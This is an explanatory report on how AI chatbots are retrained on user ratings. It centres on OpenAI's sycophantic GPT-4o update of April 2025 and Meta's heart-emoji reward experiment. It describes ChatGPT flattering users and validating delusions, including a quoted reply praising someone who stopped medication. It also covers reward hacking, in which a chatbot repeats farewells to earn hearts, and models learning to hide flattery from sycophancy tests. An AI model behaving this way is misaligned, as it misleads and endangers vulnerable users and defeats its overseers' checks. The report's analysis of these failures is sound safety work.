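# Rapid retraining of AI systems on user feedback: effects on safety and fairness, and the release checks that catch them

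## How AI products are retrained on user feedback

Many AI products keep changing after their release. The developer of a chatbot or a coding assistant records how people use it, trains the model further on those records and replaces the old version with the new one. An update is any such change to a deployed model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. OpenAI made five major updates to one ChatGPT model in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can release an update as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an analysis of six US developers' privacy policies, found that all six appear to train on users' conversations by default.

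Retraining on user feedback can make a product better at what people use it for, but it can also make the model less safe, or worse for some groups than for others.

### The retraining cycle

1. The developer deploys a version of the model, and people use it.
2. Software in the product records user signals, which are measured reactions such as a thumbs-up, a suggested edit that a programmer keeps, or a return visit the next day.
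3. Engineers turn the signals into training material. Either they pick out good responses for the model to imitate, or they compute a reward, a number that scores each response.
4. A training program adjusts the weights. The result is a candidate, an updated model that the developer has not yet released to all users.
5. The developer tests the candidate on fixed sets of prompts, and often in an A/B test as well, a trial in which randomly chosen users get the candidate while the rest keep the current model.
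6. If the results are good enough, everyone gets the candidate, and its responses supply the data for the next round.

The last step creates a feedback loop, because a model that learns from its own use influences the data it later learns from. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described this effect from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. For example, a recipe assistant that mostly suggests pasta will collect most of its ratings on pasta. Such loops make it hard to predict before release how a model will behave. Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomness or shielding part of the data from the model's influence.

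There is also a technical reason to repeat the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data works best when the responses being judged come from the current model or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. Judgements of an older model's responses are therefore less useful for training a newer one.

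### How feedback changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler of the two main methods. The developer collects prompts and good responses to them, and training makes the model more likely to produce those responses, word by word. The examples may come from human writers, other models, or responses that users kept.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only judgements of responses. Lambert describes it in three steps. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally trains the first model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

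A reward model is a model that predicts how well a response will be rated. In the classic version a person sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each a score *r*, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The chance that the person prefers A is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score any number of responses that no person has read. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since a reward model only approximates what people think.

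Users seldom compare two responses side by side, so a developer who wants to learn from them has to adapt training methods that rely on such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this using the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would receive one. Every response without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just moved on. The chatbot model then wrote four responses to each prompt, and the team used the highest-scoring one for training. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. One training run took 256 high-end processors a day or two.

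A developer can end up doing reinforcement learning without building a reward model at all. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, proved this for the case in which each new version learns only from the outputs that people kept. The argument is short. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, moves the weights in the direction

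average of *R* × ∇ log π(response | prompt),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the response, ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the response more likely, and *R* is the reward. Set *R* to 1 for a kept response and 0 for a discarded one. The discarded responses drop out of the average, and what remains is the direction that supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses would take anyway. So the users' habits of keeping and discarding act as a reward function, one that nobody wrote down and nobody can inspect. Corrêa and colleagues point out that it could pull against safety training.

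Their experiment still shows why developers would want to do it. They put a small language model through five rounds of retraining on three kinds of planning puzzle, keeping only the solutions that a checking program accepted. The number of puzzles solved rose by 196% for two kinds and by 401% for the third. The models were trained and tested on the same puzzles, which suits a study of self-improvement but means the figures overstate the gains to expect on new problems. User feedback is also less reliable than the checking program, which judges every plan correctly, because a user may keep a bad response.

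### Annotators and users

The human feedback in the original method came from paid annotators, who follow detailed written instructions and often work for an outside data company. Lambert describes one of the smaller contracts, which cost about $500,000 for about six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a good part of the early batches likely to be wasted. Users provide far more feedback, and they do it for free. Han and colleagues also argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the product's intended users.

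Users follow no guidelines, and they judge answers to their own questions. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since combining the roles may encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A company can split the roles among hired annotators, but with product feedback the same person nearly always does both. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes paid reviewers working through real users' conversations, so the two kinds of feedback are not entirely separate.

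User signals can be explicit or implicit. Explicit signals are deliberate ratings, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two responses. Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit, a customer rephrases a question, or a reader returns the next day. Definitions vary, and Han and colleagues count even the heart emoji as implicit. Implicit signals are plentiful, unlike explicit ones, but they are harder to interpret, because someone who returns may be pleased with yesterday's answer or still stuck on the problem.

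Results from training on implicit signals are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on what people wrote after an unsatisfactory answer improved responses to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) had more success by comparing a model's original response with what it would have written had it seen the user's next message. This improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and eye gaze from 59 paid participants. The extra data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

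### Why agile methods fit trained models poorly

The practice of retraining in short cycles comes from agile software development, in which developers build a program through small, frequent releases and use people's reactions to each one to shape the next. The principles behind the Agile Manifesto, which a group of programmers published in 2001, recommend releasing software every couple of weeks to every couple of months, preferably at the shorter interval, and treat working software as the main measure of progress.

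Programmers can usually change one part of a program and leave the rest alone. A team that rewrites the function for calculating sales tax can test that function by itself and restore the old code if the new version fails in use. Sculley and colleagues argued in 2015 that the parts of a machine learning system cannot be separated this way. In a model with many inputs, a shift in the values of one can change how much the model relies on all the others. Changing the choice of data or any training setting can have the same effect. They named this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They argued that the deeper reason is that engineers use machine learning precisely when they cannot write the desired behaviour down as rules, so they have no complete specification to test against.

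Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can produce misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and reports that it appears across model families and sizes, even when the training adjusts only a tiny set of added weights. Why it spreads so far is not yet known, and the measured amount depends a good deal on who or what does the scoring. A developer therefore cannot tell from the purpose of an update which behaviours need retesting, although not every update noticeably changes every behaviour.

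What a model learns from one kind of conversation also affects how it behaves in others. A person who asks for a shorter answer may want brevity for this task, or always, or may just be in a hurry. The developer must decide both what to learn from a message and when to apply it, which *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats as the central problem of learning from users.

Agile teams are also protected because someone reads the complaint and decides whether the customer is right. In a retraining cycle, the training program converts thousands of reactions into changes to the model's weights without that step. If the result is bad, the developer cannot remove one learned behavior the way a programmer deletes a line of code. The usual remedy is a rollback of the whole model to an earlier version, which loses the update's improvements along with its faults.

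### Regression, drift and group gaps

A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable in the previous version and is worse in the new one. For example, if a health chatbot used to send people with chest pain to a doctor and recommends breathing exercises after an update, that is a regression even if its average rating went up.

Drift is gradual change over many updates, or in the users and the data, that may not show up in any single comparison. If a developer accepts any candidate whose safety score falls by less than one point from the previous version, twenty updates that each lower the score by half a point will all pass, and the model will end up ten points lower.

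OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, an increase that did not look especially alarming at the time. The habit grew over later versions, and staff eventually traced it to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, yet during training the word's use rose at nearly the same rate without it. Some of the model's responses containing the word were also included in the examples for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. The reward was for a style that OpenAI had chosen and did not come from user ratings, but a trait that users reward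 could spread in the same way.

A group gap is the difference in error rate or quality of service between two groups of people. Suppose a support assistant answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Spanish, a gap of ten points. An update brings English to 94% and leaves Spanish at 80%, which widens the gap to 14 points. Nobody gets worse service and the average has improved, so a search for regressions would find none.

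### Changes that leave the weights alone

A product's behavior can also change overnight without any change to its weights. Developers steer most chat products with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make responses shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. Users had already been complaining that spring about two other changes. One lowered the default for how long the model reasons before it answers. The other introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session, which made it forgetful.

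The software that runs the model can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

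If quality falls in the week of a model update, the cause may be the new weights or something else, such as a misconfigured server. Anyone who runs a retraining cycle has to distinguish between the two. Failing to do so can also affect the training data, because the logs record a thumbs-down the same way whether the model or the server caused the bad response.

### Where the harm could come from

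When a product gets worse after months of rapid retraining, the harm could come from the feedback, the number of updates, their speed, or weak checks.

If the feedback rewards the wrong thing, one large update a year on the same thumbs-up data could do as much damage as frequent small ones, and slowing down would not help. If each update weakens the model's safety training a little, whatever the data, the number of updates matters, and fewer, larger ones might be safer. Speed matters separately, because fifty updates in a week leave less time than fifty in five years for a slow harm, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, to show up before the next round of training begins. Speed may also help in some respects, since Sculley and colleagues thought feedback loops were harder to notice when they develop gradually, as they may when a team rarely updates its model. If the checks are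 weak, a bad candidate that a good test would have stopped will get through at any pace.

Real incidents tend to mix these causes. OpenAI's troubled April 2025 update added a reward based on user ratings, and the release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the incident alone cannot show how much each contributed. Controlled experiments can better separate the causes by varying the number of updates while holding the feedback fixed, or by training on the same schedule with different feedback signals.

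## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of user feedback making a chatbot worse. OpenAI published two explanations, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

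### From the March version to the rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. On 27 March 2025 OpenAI released a version that staff called GG. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements in coding, following instructions and guessing what users meant. That month chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

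For the next update, engineers trained many candidates in slightly different ways. They picked the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and compared them in an A/B test on some users. The winner was a version called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off, but OpenAI decided to release it.

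The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to the release note, the model was better at choosing when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics, and subtle changes had made it more proactive. The note did not mention that OpenAI had changed how the model learned from users' ratings.

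Users complained right away. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other responses were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

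Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and the company says this quickly removed much of the harm. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, says that system prompts affect responses less than further training does.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began rolling ChatGPT back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users were switched first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a release lasting a few days could reach many of them.

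### What changed in training

OpenAI described its update process in a longer explanation on 2 May. After supervised fine-tuning, engineers run reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. Teams develop many small changes to this process, test them independently and combine them in one model.

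The April update combined several changes, including more recent training data and changes to memory and the use of user feedback. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one, and two separate changes each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.8 points higher, but with both it scores 0.4 points lower. A team that tested the changes one at a time would not see this reversal.

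Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the OpenAI teams that met on the Monday of the rollback concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, wrote that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

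The thumbs-based reward is therefore the most likely cause, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates its effect. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had released only high-level summaries of its fixes, with no technical details and no way for outsiders to verify them.

### Why the release gates did not stop it

A release gate is a check that a candidate model must pass before it reaches more users. OpenAI described four kinds for its ChatGPT updates: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, A/B tests and spot checks by experts.

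OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good, even on the tests of behaviour. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process. Testing for sycophancy would have been feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022 and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets made for the purpose.

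The safety evaluations included blocking tests, which a model must pass before release. These focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who asks for illicit advice. A model can pass such tests and still give a terrible answer to someone who isn't malicious, such as a person who wants praise for giving up medication. OpenAI also tested responses to high-stakes questions about suicide and health, but it has not published HH's scores on those tests. It used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress than to block launches.

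In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the candidate, HH, while OpenAI tracked their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how they used the product. HH did well. But training had rewarded HH for the kind of response that gets a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up as a sign of quality, so a model that had learned to earn ratings through flattery would do well in both. OpenAI admitted that the test lacked the right signals to reveal the problem.

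In the spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with each candidate. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought HH felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. The Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Georgetown Law's open questions include who authorised the release and what OpenAI already knew about the risk.

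OpenAI has described the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective doubts of a few expert testers. It went with the results, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". No test measured sycophancy, so the good scores in mathematics and coding were irrelevant to the testers' concern, and their impressions were the company's only evidence about it. This one case cannot show that expert impressions are generally more reliable than measurements, since OpenAI has not said how often its testers worried about updates that turned out fine.

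### The restored version

The rollback restored GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored an older version, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It changed GG's system prompt instead.

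GG may have become sycophantic in much the same way as HH. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If GG had already moved towards flattery, comparing it with HH would understate how far the model had drifted since 2024. A frozen baseline, an old version kept unchanged for comparison, could have exposed the whole change if someone had measured sycophancy in both the baseline and HH.

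### Harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

HH cannot explain all of these cases, because it was the general release for only about four days and the reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, a month before HH's release, and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents' lawsuit concerns ChatGPT's behaviour over a much longer period than the days HH was in use.

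The evidence against the update consists mainly of responses that users posted at the time and OpenAI's admission that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The previous version might have given much the same response in some of these cases. Nobody has published a comparison of the two versions on the same prompts, so it is unknown how much additional harm the update caused in the few days it was in use.

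Harm of this kind would also be hard to see in an average. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is equivalent to 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. Mental health professionals who spoke to the reporters thought the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

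Return visits, which had counted in HH's favour, are also an ambiguous sign, because people can use ChatGPT more each day without being better off. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, and surveyed more than 4,000 other users. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

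### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's two statements included a long list of changes. Some are visible in its later publications, while outsiders have little means of checking others.

| Promise in April and May 2025 | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when A/B results look good | No example in the release notes |
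| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before some releases | No mention in the release notes to August 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Many small updates announced, few with limitations |
| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction | Unclear, as OpenAI does not publish its reward weights |
| Let users choose from several personalities | In place by late 2025 |

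The sycophancy test is the clearest improvement. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

However, OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, which creates a problem similar to the one with thumbs-up ratings. A model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scoring method detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term but warns that it could be more dangerous in the long term because users would not notice it.

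There is some independent evidence of the improvement, though it concerns mental health more than flattery. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

There is less evidence that a bad result now stops a release. OpenAI reported that the new default model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of disallowed content, threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative material. It released the model and promised improvements. Its staff had judged the sexual content to be of low severity, and another current model, o4-mini, performed about as badly on threatening hate speech. The promise of May 2025 covered behaviour such as deception and personality, so OpenAI did not strictly break it. But the company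 could still weigh a regression in a safety test against the benefits of a release.

Monitoring after release caught at least one bad update. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it to users, because its own automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of responses.

OpenAI gave an October 2025 update much closer attention than the April one. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, and said that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance, and compares the model's August and October versions, which at least let people outside the company see what had changed.

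Most small updates get a short description instead. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a change to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe", but gave no test results or known limitations. Its note from August 2024 was even less informative. OpenAI announced an update that users tended to prefer and admitted that it could not yet explain exactly how the responses differed.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

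OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected that the new model was colder, and the company soon restored the old one for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left access for outside developers unchanged. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported another reason: officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

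By the time GPT-4o was removed, some people depended on it. One man in Arizona said it had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions over its removal. Rolling back the April update after four days had been fairly easy, and users had asked for it, but removing a warm and agreeable model after many months was much harder.

OpenAI says that these users' feedback about GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company had commercial reasons to make its models warmer, too. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A warm model can still disagree with users, but a developer that uses their approval to train for warmth has to keep checking that the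 model does not also become sycophantic.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

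Eight US states filed their own suits in October 2026, citing the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company sought to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5 show that it now tests for sycophancy, but they cannot show whether the testing before each release was sufficient. The complaints are allegations, and they cover far more than the April update. If any of the cases reach trial, internal documents could show who approved HH and how clearly the testers had warned against it.

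## Choosing a user signal and how much weight to give it

A developer who trains on user reactions has to decide which reactions to count and how much weight to give them. OpenAI used a reward based on thumbs ratings in GPT-4o, which Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, cite as evidence that feedback buttons can change how a model behaves. Meta has published much more than OpenAI about a reward of this kind, including the results of trying three different weights.

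### Comparing the signals

Some of the best figures on how often people react come from studies of two products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyses nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers using a coding assistant inside Google. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) covers about 228,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in 2022. The table combines their figures with Han and colleagues' figures for heart emoji in the Meta AI chatbot.

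| Signal | How common | When it arrives | Who gives it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of messages at Google, about 4.5% for BlenderBot 3 | Within the conversation | A minority, often very pleased or very annoyed | Whether the answer was correct |
| Heart emoji | 0.1% of messages | Often at the end of a conversation | Mostly people in personal or emotional chats | Whether the answer was correct, or what displeased people |
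| Tone of the next message | Positive or negative in about 8% of messages at Google | With the next message | People who continue the conversation | What people thought if they left after one answer |
| Kept work | Wherever the software records edits | Seconds, or longer if the developer checks that the edit survives | Users of tools that produce text or code | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
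| Return visits | Measurable for every user | Days or weeks | Everyone, including people who never click | Which response mattered, and why |

User ratings can be unreliable, even though they look like the most direct signal. Xu's team paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of BlenderBot's messages. The crowdworkers considered 90% of the messages that users had liked to be good, but also 82% of the messages that nobody had rated, so a thumbs-up added little information. They also approved of 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

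People may also approve of conversations that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received more thumbs-ups than average.

Follow-up messages are more plentiful than ratings, but they have to be interpreted. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify each message as positive, negative or neutral, and its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because complaints, unlike praise, can get a programmer a better answer. A programmer may also complain about a correct answer that they do not understand. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment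 Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tried other measures, including the length of the user's reply.

Automated judges can miss problems that these messages reveal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model rewrote its responses with or without the user's feedback. The versions without feedback fixed the user's complaint less often, yet an AI judge preferred them in most settings. A team that relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that the feedback was useless.

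The same signal can mean different things in different products. In a chat with a fictional character, a user who keeps talking is probably enjoying it. In Google's coding assistant, programmers sent an average of about ten messages in conversations with a negative tone and about six in positive ones, so a long conversation more often signaled trouble. Tracking whether users keep the AI's work also suits only some products. Nam and colleagues note that acceptance rates are useful for autocompletion but not for a conversational assistant, whose users may have nothing to accept.

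### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs with retention, which they defined as whether a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They adjusted for differences such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day.

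The results are given as odds, the probability that a user stays divided by the probability that the user leaves. A ten-point increase in a user's first-day heart percentage was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds would mean a chance of about 52%.

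This was enough for the team to choose hearts, but it is weak evidence that earning more hearts would keep more users. People who already like a chatbot may both send more hearts and come back more often.

The team's reward model scored each response in the context of up to ten preceding turns of conversation. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, it scored a response that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only the tone and style of responses.

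Hearts also lack the side-by-side comparisons that reward models usually learn from. If a response to a grateful user gets a heart and a response to a tax question does not, writing quality may not be the reason. To measure the effect of losing these comparisons, the team took a public set of paired responses, discarded one from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two responses was only 3% lower than with the full pairs. That test used preferences collected for research, so it may understate the difficulty of learning from real users' hearts.

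Next, Han and colleagues checked whether the reward model could predict the results of A/B tests. They took ten past versions of the chatbot, averaged each version's scores on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the averages with the changes in hearts measured when Meta tested those versions on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that the score could help decide which candidates to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

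But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. Training a model to raise a score can produce responses that score well for reasons other than users liking them, and the score may become a worse measure of what users like.

In the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of the chatbot. The reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

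| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions from users | (comparison) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score in offline tests | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in offline tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts produced only about 1,000 hearts without the new reward, 1,097 with a weight of 0.1, and 1,280 with a weight of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater and the benefit of the smaller weight could be slight.

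Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages can mislead because this kind of score has no natural zero, so the differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means the reward model predicts that people would prefer the original version's response over that of the version with the highest weight on hearts about 56% of the time.

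Safety got slightly worse at a weight of 0.1 and no worse at 0.3. The paper gives no margins of error for the offline scores, so small differences between the columns may be noise.

Among the ten most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship. People had also given the most hearts in these uses before. Someone who asks how to fix a spreadsheet rarely sends a heart, so the reward contains little information about how to answer that person well.

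The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Response length changed by no more than 2%. The chatbot also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

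This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. Han and colleagues saw repetitive farewells only at the higher weight and thought a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. However, "bye" was already almost three times as common at 0.1 as in the original version, so the problem had begun before it was obvious from reading the responses.

### Why hearts worked against refusals

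People rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request, even when the refusal was right. The training data counted every response without a heart as a zero, so the reward model learned to give some valid refusals low scores.

Han and colleagues used a simple safety classifier to filter out examples that encouraged unsafe behaviour, but this brought only marginal improvement. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that a filter can remove harmful answers that received hearts but cannot add hearts to good refusals. Even if the filter removed every refusal, the remaining examples would still train the reward model to favour warm and obliging answers.

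The team left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. That approach assumes the safety reward model can detect the kinds of harm that rewarding hearts encourages. Meta had trained it on prompts with harmful intent, such as requests for dangerous instructions, so it might not give a low score to a warm message that urges a lonely person to cut off their family.

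It also assumes that safe behaviour carries over from one set of prompts to another. During training, Meta used the heart reward to select responses to ordinary users and the safety reward to select responses to adversarial prompts. The safety reward was not used to screen the responses to ordinary users, so the chatbot had to apply what it learned from obvious attacks to everyday conversations.

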